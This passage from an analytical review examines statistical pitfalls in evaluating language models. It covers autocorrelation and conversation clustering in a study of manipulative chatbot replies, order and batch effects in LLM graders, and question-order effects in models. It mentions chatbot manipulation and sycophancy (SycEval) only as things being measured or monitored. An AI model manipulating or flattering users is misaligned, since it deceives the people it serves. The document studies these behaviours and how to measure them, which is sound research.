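| Smoothed step length | 0.093 | 0.653 | 11,395 | 7,503 | 0.001 |
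| Compression distance between prompt and reply | 0.047 | 0.106 | 11,574 | 10,772 | 0.128 |
| Change in distance from the opening topic | −0.041 | −0.352 | 10,635 | 12,990 | 0.001 |

The compression distance measures how little text the prompt and the reply share. It has almost no autocorrelation, and its effective sample under the formula is 93% of the number of turns, yet it fails the bootstrap by a wide margin. The smoothed step length has much stronger autocorrelation but passes easily. The last metric has negative autocorrelation, which makes its effective sample larger than the number of turns.

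Bartlett's formula on its own passes all 65 associations. Every one of the 30 failures comes from the bootstrap.

The formula has little effect because the labels are only moderately persistent. For Toughness, the product of the autocorrelations is 0.922 × 0.315 = 0.29, which gives an effective sample size of 55% of the turns. The one-series formula would have given about 460 turns because it in effect treats the label as constant within a conversation. With 6,260 effective observations, a correlation of 0.186 is about 15 standard errors from zero.

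The bootstrap result is far less precise. If the resampled correlations roughly follow a bell curve, a p-value of 0.059 implies a standard error of about 0.10. About 100 independent turns would give the same standard error, which is fewer turns than there are conversations (202).

### Differences between conversations

The formula can't account for this loss of precision because it uses autocorrelations that Schessl computes within each conversation, around that conversation's own mean, which removes any difference between conversations. The bootstrap keeps those differences, since a draw that includes several highly manipulative conversations will contain many manipulative turns.

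Differences between conversations account for 40.3% of the variation in the manipulation label. If they also account for 50% of the variation in some unrelated metric, the products of the label and the metric from any two turns of the same conversation correlate at about 0.2, however far apart the turns are. With an average of 58 turns per conversation, the design effect is about 12, and unequal conversation lengths increase it. Bartlett's formula accounts only for the part of the correlation that fades as turns get further apart.

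Toughness is Schessl's lead example of this. Its pooled correlation with manipulation is 0.186, but the correlation falls to 0.024 when Schessl compares each turn only with others in the same conversation. Most of the pooled correlation therefore comes from differences between conversations, and the metric is almost useless for telling which replies within a conversation are manipulative.

The likely reason is conversation length. A running total rises as a conversation goes on, so it will correlate with manipulation if the long conversations in the corpus contain a larger share of manipulative turns. Another of Schessl's metrics, which divides the same running total by the number of turns so far, supports this explanation. Its correlation with manipulation is −0.036 (bootstrap p = 0.34).

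Passing the bootstrap doesn't rule out this kind of explanation. Of the 35 associations that survived, 21 lose more than half their size or change sign when Schessl centres the data within conversations. These 21 may still help identify conversations that deserve a closer look, but a monitor that flags individual replies needs a correlation that holds within conversations. Resampling whole conversations also preserves any effect of turn position, such as when a metric and a label both tend to rise towards the end.

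Autocorrelation is only part of the problem in this corpus, despite the paper's title. An evaluator who only measured the autocorrelations and applied Bartlett's formula would have reported all 65 associations.

The formula can also fail when persistence is the only problem. In Schessl's simulations, where conversations don't differ in their underlying averages, it still gave false positives in up to 52.0% of cases. As with Bertrand and colleagues' state wages, the estimates of autocorrelation were too low, averaging about 0.75 when the true value was 0.9. Some of the simulated labels also stayed correlated for longer than geometric decay allows. The bootstrap alone gave false positives in 4.7% to 6.3% of cases.

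### What a failed test means

An association that fails the bootstrap may still be real, because failure means only that 202 conversations don't provide enough evidence to rule out a zero correlation. Toughness fails with a p-value of 0.059, while another running total, with a correlation of 0.206, passes with a p-value of 0.032. These results are nearly the same, so it would be odd to call one association genuine and the other an artifact.

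The first version of the paper, from April 2026, called the failures artifacts and put their share at 42%, based on 81 associations. The November version calls the figure a failure share and no longer claims that the failures are artifacts. Schessl also chose how to treat missing values at the start of conversations after some initial analyses, and three alternative treatments give failure shares of 36.1%, 36.7% and 42.2%. Roughly 35% to 45% would be a fairer summary of this corpus than 46.2%.

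Schessl also simulated real associations to measure how often the stricter criterion misses them. With a true correlation of 0.05 and very persistent series, it detected the association 28% of the time, against 83% for the ordinary test. But at the same persistence, the ordinary test also found an association 61% of the time when none existed, so its advantage is mostly illusory. With label persistence closer to that of the real corpus, the stricter criterion detected even these small correlations at least 96% of the time. However, the simulated conversations don't differ in their underlying averages, and those differences make the real correlations very uncertain. The stricter criterion is therefore probably less able to detect small effects in the real data, by an unknown amount.

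Some of the 35 remaining findings may still be false, because screening with a faulty test and then confirming at the 5% level gives chance findings a second opportunity to pass. When Schessl simulated whole studies of 113 tests, the average share of false findings under this procedure ranged from 4.7% to 68.2% and was highest when no association was real. Applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure directly to the corrected p-values of all 113 tests kept the share at or below 3.9%. This stricter procedure gives 30 findings on the real corpus.

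The procedure needs enough resamples, though. With 2,000, the smallest possible bootstrap p-value is 0.0010, but a single finding among 113 tests needs a p-value of 0.05/113 (0.00044) or lower. One true association therefore can't pass by itself, however strong it is. In 87 simulated studies with exactly one true association, the procedure found it once. Using 19,999 resamples solves this problem and adds one finding on the real corpus, for a total of 31.

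Schessl had also set aside 50 conversations to see which findings would replicate. In the primary analysis, 10 of the 35 associations that passed the corrected test in the other 152 conversations replicated under a strict criterion, compared with 2 of the 21 that passed only the ordinary test. The higher rate for the first group is as expected, but the counts are small. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.18, and it treats the associations as independent although many share a label or a metric. The gap is wider in a secondary analysis, where 13 of the 35 replicated, compared with 1 of the 21.

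### Four users

One of the four users supplied 79.1% of the turns. The bootstrap treats conversations as independent of each other, the usual assumption about clusters in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015). But two conversations with the same user may well be similar in topic, style and length. If so, the 202 conversations provide less information than 202 independent observations would.

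Schessl left out each user in turn and, under a slightly different version of the criterion, found failure shares from 43.3% to 67.5%, compared with 47.8% for all four users. The finding that many associations fail is therefore fairly stable, but individual associations are not. For example, compression distance correlates at 0.131 with the co-construction label. This correlation has the smallest p-value possible with 2,000 resamples and was one of only two pre-registered hypotheses that the primary analysis of the 50 held-out conversations confirmed, but its sign changes when one of the users is left out. The held-out conversations couldn't have shown this because they came from the same group of users.

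Treating users as the clusters wouldn't fix the analysis, because there are only four users. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, warn that standard tests can produce too many false positives even with 5 to 30 clusters. Chiang, Sasaki and Wang (2023), in *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, show that the usual methods also fail when one cluster makes up too much of the data. The corpus can show that the choice of unit changes the results, but it can't support conclusions about chatbot users in general.

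The model that labeled the conversations worked through each one in batches of 30 turns. For every batch after the first, it could see its labels for the previous five turns, so some of the labels' persistence may come from the model copying its earlier labels. A computational linguist reviewed a sample and found the labels reasonable, but nobody measured agreement between independent annotators. Other researchers also can't fully recompute the metrics, because 29 of the 66 depend on settings that Schessl withholds, citing responsible disclosure.

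### Conversations with human labels

On three public corpora with human-labelled utterances, the same procedure gave failure shares of 0%, 0% and 5.3%. These labels have a lag-1 autocorrelation that is near zero or negative, so the product in Bartlett's formula is also close to zero. The ordinary test can be adequate for such labels, provided they also don't differ much between conversations. The low failure shares are good evidence against applying the 46.2% to other data.

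A fourth dataset, AnnoMI, contains expert-annotated counselling dialogues, with 4,817 client and 4,882 therapist utterances. Schessl correlated eight simple measures of utterance length and vocabulary with three labels, and computed each of the 24 confidence intervals twice, by resampling utterances and by resampling whole recordings. The intervals from whole recordings were wider by a median factor of 1.725. Since interval width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, this is like losing two thirds of the data.

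The effect depends heavily on how a measure is built. These are the results for "change talk", in which a client speaks in favour of changing their behaviour:

| Measure of utterance length | r | Interval from utterances | Interval from recordings | Width ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change since the last utterance | 0.136 | 0.109 to 0.165 | 0.105 to 0.171 | 1.17 |
| Length | 0.238 | 0.212 to 0.264 | 0.190 to 0.287 | 1.86 |
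| Average over 20 utterances | 0.053 | 0.016 to 0.092 | −0.048 to 0.156 | 2.68 |
| Running total | 0.114 | 0.082 to 0.145 | −0.033 to 0.221 | 4.01 |

The running total again has the largest penalty, and its interval now includes zero. Of the 24 correlations, 21 pass the ordinary test, and 17 of those still have an interval that excludes zero after resampling whole recordings. That is a much smaller loss than in the chatbot corpus. The labels come from people, so a model judge can't be responsible for the wider intervals. The dialogues are between humans, so they are evidence about conversations as data, not about language models in particular.

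### How often researchers make this mistake

Schessl also searched the ACL Anthology of language technology papers, the preprint server arXiv and the reviewing site OpenReview for papers that test turn-level data. The search produced 443 records. Schessl ran an automated screen on the full text of 256, which flagged 208 for statistical tests on pooled turns. Ten of these used terms for statistical dependence. Schessl read all ten and concluded that two independent papers had dealt with the problem. Li and colleagues (2025) clustered their standard errors by conversation, and Wu and colleagues (2026) averaged each run before testing.

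The data don't support the claim that only 2 of 208 papers handle the dependence between turns correctly. The screen flagged a paper whenever words about turns appeared within 300 characters of words about statistical tests, and Schessl didn't read most of the flagged papers to check whether they had pooled turns. Authors may also have handled the dependence in words the screen didn't search for, and some papers appear more than once.

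A closer reading of 30 papers gives a less bleak picture. Twenty contained no statistical test on pooled turns. Of the other ten, five ignored the dependence between turns, four dealt with it partly and one dealt with it properly. Schessl chose these papers for convenience, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for the field either. They include some large examples of the problem, such as SycEval, a 2025 study of flattery in language models that tested 15,345 pooled responses as if they were independent.

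## Judging many items in one conversation

The model that labelled Schessl's conversations had some of its own earlier labels in its context. Many automated graders similarly judge items together because it is cheaper. Every request repeats the same instructions, and *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) notes that putting b items in one request divides the per-item cost of those instructions by b. Judging items together this way assumes that the verdict on one item doesn't depend on the others.

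### Histories of mostly "yes" or mostly "no"

A 2026 experiment tested this assumption by measuring what its author calls the accumulated message effect on LLM judgments (AMEL). Twelve models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered yes-or-no questions about whether a piece of code was ready for production, whether an online comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. Each of these three domains had 21 items, some clear-cut and some borderline.

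The models judged each of 63 items ten times in a fresh context and ten times after each of 12 constructed histories. Each history contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 turns of correct verdicts on other items, with the verdicts mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly balanced. A complete set was 8,190 calls per model (63 items × 13 contexts × 10 repetitions). The total across all models was 84,088, which is not a multiple of 8,190 because two Gemini models completed only part of the set.

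For each model, item and history, the paper computes a bias score:

bias = P(prevailing verdict | history) − P(prevailing verdict | fresh context)

The average is about −0.05, or five percentage points. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the scores gives d = −0.17, a small effect by the usual conventions.

The paper's abstract describes this as a shift towards the history's most common verdict, but a negative score in this formula means a shift away from it. The average score is −0.107 after mostly-"no" histories, so "no" became less common, and +0.049 after mostly-"yes" histories, so "yes" became more common. Taken literally, these scores mean that both kinds of history made the models more lenient.

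The paper's examples support the literal reading. In a fresh context, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected each of five borderline comments, including an angry demand for a refund, ten times out of ten. After ten turns of mostly rejections, it approved all five every time, and the paper scores each change as −1. In code review, the same model's probability of "yes" started at 0.13 and rose after both kinds of history. Its average score after a balanced 50-turn history was −0.30, which can't be a fall in "yes" answers, because the probability of "yes" could fall by at most 0.13.

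The experiment is good evidence that a history of judgments changes later ones, but poor evidence that models imitate the majority verdict. A run of bad examples may instead make a borderline item look acceptable by comparison. But mostly-"yes" histories also increased approvals, which that comparison wouldn't explain, so some of the leniency probably comes from having any earlier judgments in the context.

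### What made the shift larger

The shift was about twice as large on items where a model's ten fresh answers were closely divided (d = −0.36) as on items where all ten agreed (d = −0.15). This is a problem for anyone using a model as a grader, because borderline items most need a careful verdict. The models' uncertainty predicted the shift better than the author's labels did. About four fifths of the results on items labelled "ambiguous" came from models that had given the same answer all ten times.

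Mostly-"no" histories had more effect than mostly-"yes" ones. On the same items, the average change in either direction was 1.52 times as large.

Longer histories didn't increase the effect. The fitted trend is about 0.2 percentage points over the 45 turns between the shortest history and the longest. A gradual build-up of bias would have produced a much steeper trend, so the effect seems to arise within the first five turns.

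The author also placed five mostly-"no" turns at the start, at the end or throughout an otherwise balanced 50-turn history. In code review, two models' scores averaged −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38 for these three placements, and the paper concludes that any five biased turns are enough. But the same models averaged about −0.38 after a fully balanced 50-turn history, so the five biased turns may have added nothing.

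A more informative control replaced the 50 judgments with simple factual questions and answers. GPT-4.1 Nano's score moved from −0.30 to −0.05, which isn't significantly different from zero. Llama's moved from −0.45 to −0.18. For these two models, most of the effect came from the earlier judgments rather than from a long context alone.

Missing answers make the size of the overall effect less certain. About 7% of responses contained no clear "yes" or "no", and these responses were more common in fresh contexts (9.7%) than after a history (6.3% to 7.4%). Filling in the missing answers to make the effect as large as possible gives d = −0.32, while filling them in to make it as small as possible gives −0.03, which is almost no effect. Neither extreme is likely.

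### What 8,387 scores are worth

The experiment produced 8,387 bias scores on only 63 items. Each item has about 133 scores, one for each combination of model and history. Scores on the same item resemble each other because judgments of some items are easier to sway than judgments of others. The paper estimates an item intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.066. The design effect is therefore 1 + 132 × 0.066 = 9.7, and the effective sample size is about 860.

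Clustering by model reduces the effective sample size even more, although its ICC is only 0.026. There are just 12 models with about 700 scores each, so the design effect is roughly 19 and the effective sample size is about 440. This sample size matters for conclusions about other models, and the earlier one for conclusions about other items.

The paper's own interval for d, clustered by item, runs from −0.21 to −0.13, as narrow as about 2,400 independent scores would give. One likely reason is that the simple formula assumes all scores on an item are positively correlated. If an item gets more "yes" answers after every history, its scores have opposite signs after mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories, so they partly cancel. The average differs clearly from zero under either correction, so the missing answers are a more serious problem than the sample size.

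### All 21 items in one conversation

In practice, a grader's history includes its own earlier verdicts. A follow-up therefore had three small models judge all 21 items of a domain in one conversation, with their verdicts left in the context. One version used a fixed order, with clearly acceptable items first, borderline ones next and clearly unacceptable ones last. The other interleaved items that should get "yes" with items that should get "no". Each model ran each order ten times per domain.

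The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14 in the fixed order, but had no significant trend in the interleaved order. The paper first interprets the rise as a self-reinforcing bias, in which early approvals lead to more approvals and later rejections to more rejections.

However, the clearly unacceptable items begin at position 14, so a model with no memory of its earlier verdicts would produce much the same climb. Interleaving spreads the easy rejections evenly over the conversation, which removes the trend whether or not the history influences the verdicts. The paper's appendix acknowledges this confound. A better test would compare each item's verdict at each position with its verdict in a fresh context.

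Interleaving doesn't remove a shift that affects the whole conversation. The average bias score was −0.116 in the interleaved order and −0.015 in the fixed order. The paper calls the interleaved result a general shift towards "no". Such a shift would be expected if the presence of earlier judgments matters more than their balance, but its direction is doubtful for the same reason as in the main experiment. If the scores follow the same convention as those for the balanced histories, the shift was towards "yes".

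### Changed verdicts with unchanged accuracy

In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) studied a more common arrangement, in which one prompt contains 25 items and the model returns all 25 verdicts in one reply. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters rated 2,000 online comments for harm and graded 2,000 short student answers. Assigning the same items to different random batches changed 11% to 22% of the pass-or-fail decisions. Trivial changes to the prompt, either renaming the items' labels or rewording the instructions, changed fewer decisions, at most 8.4%. For four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, new batches changed 6% to 15% of decisions.

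Accuracy barely registered any of this. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, and it differed from one-at-a-time grading by between −0.033 and +0.010. If e_A and e_B are the error rates in two runs and e_AB is the share of items that both get wrong, the share of decisions that differ is

e_A + e_B − 2e_AB

If two runs each misjudge 30% of items, and 22% of items are misjudged in both, the runs have equal accuracy but disagree on 16% of items. A student's correct answer can therefore fail in one batch and pass in another, even though average accuracy is the same.

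Small influences on a model's underlying score can change many decisions, because some items always lie near the pass mark. Xie and Alanwar model the scores as normally distributed with the pass mark at the median. If the batch accounts for a share D of the variance in scores, the share of decisions that differ between two batches is arccos(1 − D)/π. So 4.5% of decisions differ when D is 1%, and 14.4% differ when D is 10%.

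Grading each batch in nine different orders and taking the majority verdict left 52% to 60% of the differences between batches in place. Reordering can't average out the effect of which items share a batch, and that effect accounts for 11% to 22% of the variation in underlying scores between batches. Majority votes also remove noise slowly. Xie and Alanwar calculate that 42% to 45% of the differences would remain even if batch membership had no effect.

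This matters more for some tasks than for others. When the same five small models rated restaurant and shop reviews from one to five stars, only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions changed between batches.

Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, had two models decide which studies to include in literature reviews, one at a time and in batches of 20. Batching changed 1.3% to 26.7% of the decisions, depending on the model and the review. In one review, it raised Llama's F2-score, a measure that rewards finding relevant studies, from 0.37 to 0.46, even though 85 of the 114 changed decisions became wrong and 29 became correct.

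Batching made Llama include more studies in all four reviews where few were relevant, but its inclusion rate fell by 25 points in the one review where about half were relevant. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may drift towards including a middling share of each batch. That fits the numbers, but the evidence for the fall comes from a single review. They also note that their intervals treat decisions from the same prompt as independent, so the uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

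Judging several items together can also lower larger models' scores. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared judges that checked one criterion per call with judges that checked several. For Kimi K2.6, checking two criteria together lowered the overall score by 20 points on agentic coding, and checking four lowered it by 31. On research reports, the same model lost fewer than 3 points.

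### Counterbalancing and crossover trials

Psychologists and medical researchers have dealt with order effects for decades, because they often give the same person several treatments in turn. In the simplest crossover trial, half the participants receive treatment A and then B, and the other half receive B and then A. Each participant serves as their own control, so according to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, a crossover trial can in theory reach the same precision as a trial with separate groups while using half as many people. Pairing two models' scores on the same question, as Miller recommends, has a similar advantage.

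Using both orders is the simplest form of counterbalancing. It cancels any general change over time, such as practice or fatigue, but not carryover. Suppose drug A raises a score by 10 points over a placebo B, and 4 of those points persist into the next period. Practice also raises everyone's score by 3 points in the second period. People who take the drug first show a difference of 10 − 3 − 4 = 3 points, and people who take it second show 10 + 3 = 13. The average is 8, which is free of the practice effect but 2 points too low because half the carryover remains.

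The number of possible orders quickly becomes unmanageable as treatments are added. The 21 items of the AMEL follow-up can be ordered in about 5 × 10¹⁹ ways. A Latin square uses only as many orders as there are treatments and puts each treatment in each position once. For example, *A multi-mechanism partial counterbalancing approach for multi-session esports performance research in Counter-Strike* gave six groups of players the categories in the orders 1-2-3-4-5-6, 2-3-4-5-6-1 and so on. This balances the positions, but category 2 comes directly after category 1 in five of the six groups, so any carryover from 1 to 2 would bias the results for category 2.

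A Williams design is a Latin square that avoids this, and *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction* used one to order the sentences in a rating experiment. With four treatments it looks like this:

| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each treatment directly follows every other treatment exactly once. This balances carryover from one treatment to the next, but not longer-lasting effects. That is a limitation for language models, because a verdict from 20 turns ago is still in the context.

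Medical researchers can also leave a washout period between treatments so that the first has time to wear off. Its length depends on factors such as how quickly the body clears a drug. When stopping treatment is impractical or unsafe, researchers may instead discard the first measurements after each switch. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* calls this an analytic washout and warns that it requires untestable assumptions about how long carryover lasts.

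Neither kind of washout has a good equivalent within a session. Earlier turns stay in the context however long the evaluator waits. Adding unrelated turns doesn't remove the old verdicts, and in the AMEL control even factual questions shifted Llama's judgments. Discarding the first few verdicts after a switch would help only if earlier turns had less influence with distance, which the experiment gives no reason to expect.

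Unlike a human participant, however, a model that has judged 20 essays can judge the next one as if it were the first, because an evaluator can give it only that essay in a fresh context. The same model can then judge the same item under both treatments, with no history either time. This still compares like with like but removes carryover, so evaluators who can use fresh contexts have little need for counterbalancing.

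### When to use a fresh context

For most grading, a fresh context per item is the safest choice. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had Grok 4.1 Fast grade 50 student reports separately and in running conversations that presented the reports in two opposite orders. The running conversations shifted the grades significantly compared with separate grading. The general level of the grades did not differ significantly between the two orders, but the orders agreed only moderately on which reports were better (ICC 0.53), so a student's ranking could still depend on the order of grading.

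Zhou and colleagues also report that separate grading was better at finding weak work. It placed 41.67% of the reports with low human grades in the bottom fifth, compared with 33.33% and 25% in the running conversations. Those percentages correspond to 5, 4 and 3 reports out of 12, too few to show much.

Judging each item in a fresh context costs less than it used to, because providers can store the processed form of a shared opening and charge less for reusing it. Only the instructions are shared, so the model still doesn't see its earlier verdicts. Xie and Alanwar give the discounted input cost per item as cS + L, where S is the length of the instructions, L is the length of an item and c is the discounted price as a fraction of the full price. Without the discount, judging k items in one batch costs S/k + L per item.

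If the instructions take 2,000 tokens, each item takes 100, and the instructions get a 90% discount, judging each item in a fresh context costs the equivalent of 300 tokens per item, compared with 2,100 without the discount. An undiscounted batch of 25 costs 180 per item and a batch of 5 costs 500, so discounted fresh contexts are cheaper than small batches but more expensive than large ones. If the batch also gets the discount, it is always cheaper than fresh contexts.

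An evaluator who wants to know how a system performs when it works in batches needs to test it in batches, because testing each item in a fresh context would measure the accuracy of a different procedure. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking on 1,131 records, divided into 12 files of up to 100, with a separate conversation for each file. The researcher typed only "next" between groups of records.

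A verdict given in a fresh context is also not necessarily correct. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, the majority verdict from 15 random batches differed from the fresh verdict on 12.6% of items. But after they adjusted the pass mark to equalize the number of passes, the fresh verdict differed from the majority of 13 batches on 10.4% of items, about as often as a single batch did (11.0%). On the harm task, the four larger models ranked comments more accurately in batches because they gave many comments the same rating in fresh contexts.

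An evaluator of a batched system should therefore use test batches with the same size and ordering rule as the system's own. Running each item in at least two independent batches then shows, without human labels, what share of verdicts depend on the batch. The evaluator should treat each batch as a cluster when calculating the margin of error. The ChatGPT test has 12 clusters, and a second version, which put all 1,131 records in one conversation, has only one.

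## How one answer changes the next in a pair of questions

Unlike a long batch, a pair of questions has only two possible orders. Survey researchers test both by asking half the respondents question A first and the other half question B first.

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Al Gore was. Among people who got the Clinton question first, 50% said yes about Clinton and 60% about Gore. Among those who got the Gore question first, 68% said yes about Gore and 57% about Clinton. Gore led by 18 points in answers to the first question but by only 3 points in answers to the second.

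The effect often depends on how people answered the first question. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, examined six order effects from national surveys and found that four were concentrated among people who had given particular answers. In another experiment, 43.4% of respondents strongly favoured compulsory national service for young men when that question came first, but 33.1% did when it followed a question about young women. Most or all of the drop, depending on how Smith grouped the answers, came from people who opposed service for women.

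Smith could only compare people who happened to give different first answers, and who probably differed in other ways too. With a language model, an experimenter can write the first answer into the conversation and change nothing else.

### The QQ equality

Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, derived a prediction about order effects from the mathematics of quantum theory. It allows the share of "yes" answers to change with the order, but the share of people who give different answers to the two questions must stay the same:

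P_AB(A yes, B no) + P_AB(A no, B yes) = P_BA(B yes, A no) + P_BA(B no, A yes)

The subscripts give the order of the questions. This is the QQ equality, short for "quantum question", and q is the left side minus the right. The Gallup poll fits it closely:

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 48.99% | 56.25% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.47% | 2.55% |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.67% | 19.91% |
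| No to both | 28.86% | 21.30% |
| **Different answers** | **22.14%** | **22.46%** |

(The table leaves out people who didn't answer yes or no to both questions, so its totals differ from the published percentages.)

In the model, a person's belief is an arrow, and each question is a pair of perpendicular axes for "yes" and "no". Answering a question moves the arrow onto one of that question's axes. In the two-dimensional version, the chance of then giving a different answer to the other question depends only on the angle between the two pairs of axes, so it is the same in both orders. At 45 degrees, for example, half the respondents would give different answers to the two questions. The proof also covers beliefs with more than two dimensions.

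With 447 and 432 respondents in the two groups, q has a margin of error of about ±5.5 points, so this poll alone could have missed a moderate violation. *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2015) provides better evidence, reporting strong support from more than 70 national surveys.

The equality can fail when something other than the first answer changes between the questions. Gallup also asked whether two banned baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, and read background information before each question. In one order, 34% of people answered the two questions differently, compared with 19% in the other.

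People don't need to think in a quantum way to satisfy the equality. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that plain repetition also satisfies it. Suppose people repeat their first answer with probability r, and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. If u and v are the shares who say yes to A and B when each comes first, the share giving different answers is

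(1 − r) × [u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v]

Swapping u and v leaves this unchanged, so q is zero. With Gallup's 50% and 68% and r = 0.4, Clinton's figure when asked about second would be 57% and Gore's would be 61%, almost exactly as in the poll. The account doesn't describe people well in general, though, because it predicts larger order effects for pairs with a larger gap between u and v, and Kang notes that an earlier analysis of human data found almost no such relationship (a correlation of 0.04). But a language model that satisfied the equality might just be repeating its first answer.

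### An audit of one language model

Kang applied the test to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). Of the 18 question pairs, ten came from classic opinion surveys, three had the names changed (for example, Tony Blair and Gordon Brown replaced the American politicians), and five were new.

For each pair, Kang presented the first question and recorded the probability of each answer. Kang then wrote each possible answer into the history in turn, presented the second question, and recorded the probabilities again. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch gives the probability of every combination of answers without sampling. Kang repeated this with the questions in the opposite order. For the 13 pairs that used the letters A and B as answers, Kang also swapped which letter stood for which answer and averaged the results.

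Thirteen of the 18 pairs violated the equality by more than the permitted 0.02. This count means little because the model was nearly certain of most answers. Kang calls a pair saturated if one answer had a probability above 99% at more than half of the measured points, and 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. When the model was told to answer like an average American survey respondent, seven of the eight pairs tested were still saturated.

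If every answer were certain, q could only be −1, 0 or 1. The test would then only record whether the two answers matched in both orders, and many different processes could produce the same result. One pair showed a large order effect, with the share of "yes" answers to both questions falling from 39% in one order to zero in the other. It still satisfied the equality, with q equal to zero, because the two answers always matched.

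The assignment of letters also affected the results. For a 1997 pair about politicians' honesty, q was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other, so the average of +0.18 describes neither. In four of the 13 pairs, swapping the letters changed whether the pair passed.

Kang therefore recommends checking for near-certain answers before treating a model's probabilities as a distribution of survey responses. The 22% in the Gallup poll reflects differences between hundreds of people, and sampling one model many times under one prompt doesn't create such a population. Kang suggests mixing several personas or models instead, but warns that violations in opposite directions could then cancel out.

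### Two conversations that differ in one token

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) directly measured how the first answer affects the second. The study covers 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. It uses 120 subjects, such as chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians, with six yes-or-no questions about each. Taking every pair of questions in both orders gives 30 ordered pairs per subject, or 3,600 in total.

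Armstrong makes two conversations from each pair of questions. Both contain the same instructions and the same two questions in the same order, but Armstrong inserts "Yes" as the model's first answer in one and "No" in the other. Since only that token differs, it must cause any difference in the second answer.

Armstrong measures the second answer in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of "Yes". The coupling of a pair is

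coupling = log-odds of a second "Yes" after "Yes" − log-odds of a second "Yes" after "No"

In an invented example, a model is asked "Is chess a sport?" and then "Is chess mainly a hobby?". The probability of "Yes" to the second question is 40% after a first "Yes" and 70% after a first "No". The log-odds are ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so the coupling, the first minus the second, is −1.25. The minus sign means that a "Yes" to the first question makes a "Yes" to the second less likely.

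Log-odds can register an influence on near-certain answers, unlike a simple difference in probabilities, but a large coupling may have no practical effect. A coupling of −1.25 is a 30-point drop in the chess example but would only lower a probability of 99.9% to about 99.7%. In the 19 instruction-tuned models (those further trained to follow instructions), the second answer had a probability of at least 99% in about two thirds of the test pairs when its question was asked alone.

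Even so, in 21 of the models, the first answer changed the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the remaining model, Qwen3-0.6B, the average change was 71 points, and a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely in every pair.

In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, most couplings were negative. A negative coupling can be sensible, as in the chess example, and a positive one is sensible for "Are most politicians honest?" and "Are most politicians trustworthy?". But the share of positive couplings ranged from 12% to 100% across models on the same questions, so logical consistency can't be the whole explanation.

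The 3,600 pairs also use only 24 question wordings, which form 120 ordered pairs of wordings. Armstrong checks the results on subjects held out from the first stage of the analysis, but with the same wordings. This is good evidence that the results carry over to other sports or foods, but weaker evidence about other kinds of questions.

### How the first answer affects the second

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Armstrong takes the list at the first answer when that answer is "Yes" and subtracts from it the list at the same point when the answer is "No". The difference is a direction in the model's internal space. Averaging these directions over many questions gives one shared direction for each model.

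Armstrong tested whether this direction matters by fixing the component along it at its average value for ordinary text, across a band of layers, in both conversations. At most 15% of the coupling remained across all test pairs, and at most 17% remained in any group when the pairs were grouped by the model's certainty. Doing the same with a random direction left between 75% and 106%, so the result isn't just an effect of disturbing the model.

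Removing the direction also changed answers to questions asked alone, even when Armstrong left each text's first token untouched to limit the damage to the model's general abilities. Sixteen of the 19 instruction-tuned models kept at least 90% of those answers, but Qwen3-4B changed 34% and Qwen3-1.7B changed 40%. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general tendency to answer yes or no. The direction is necessary for most of the coupling, but removing it affects more than the model's record of the first answer.

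How later parts of the model use this direction varies much more, partly with model size. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models, the ten most important heads could reproduce the whole coupling, but in the two models with more than 70 billion parameters, the top ten reproduced only 28% and 40% of it.

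Training can also reverse the effect. Armstrong added a fixed step towards "Yes" along the direction and recorded whether the second answer moved towards "Yes" or "No". The table compares models before and after instruction tuning:

| Base model | Tuned version | Positive couplings, before and after | Questions moved towards "No", before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63% → 44% | 21% → 43% |
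| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 93% → 48% | 0% → 49% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B | 74% → 52% | 0% → 14% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 74% → 12% | 0% → 96% |

The last two rows start from the same base model, so their difference comes from later training, not from size or architecture.

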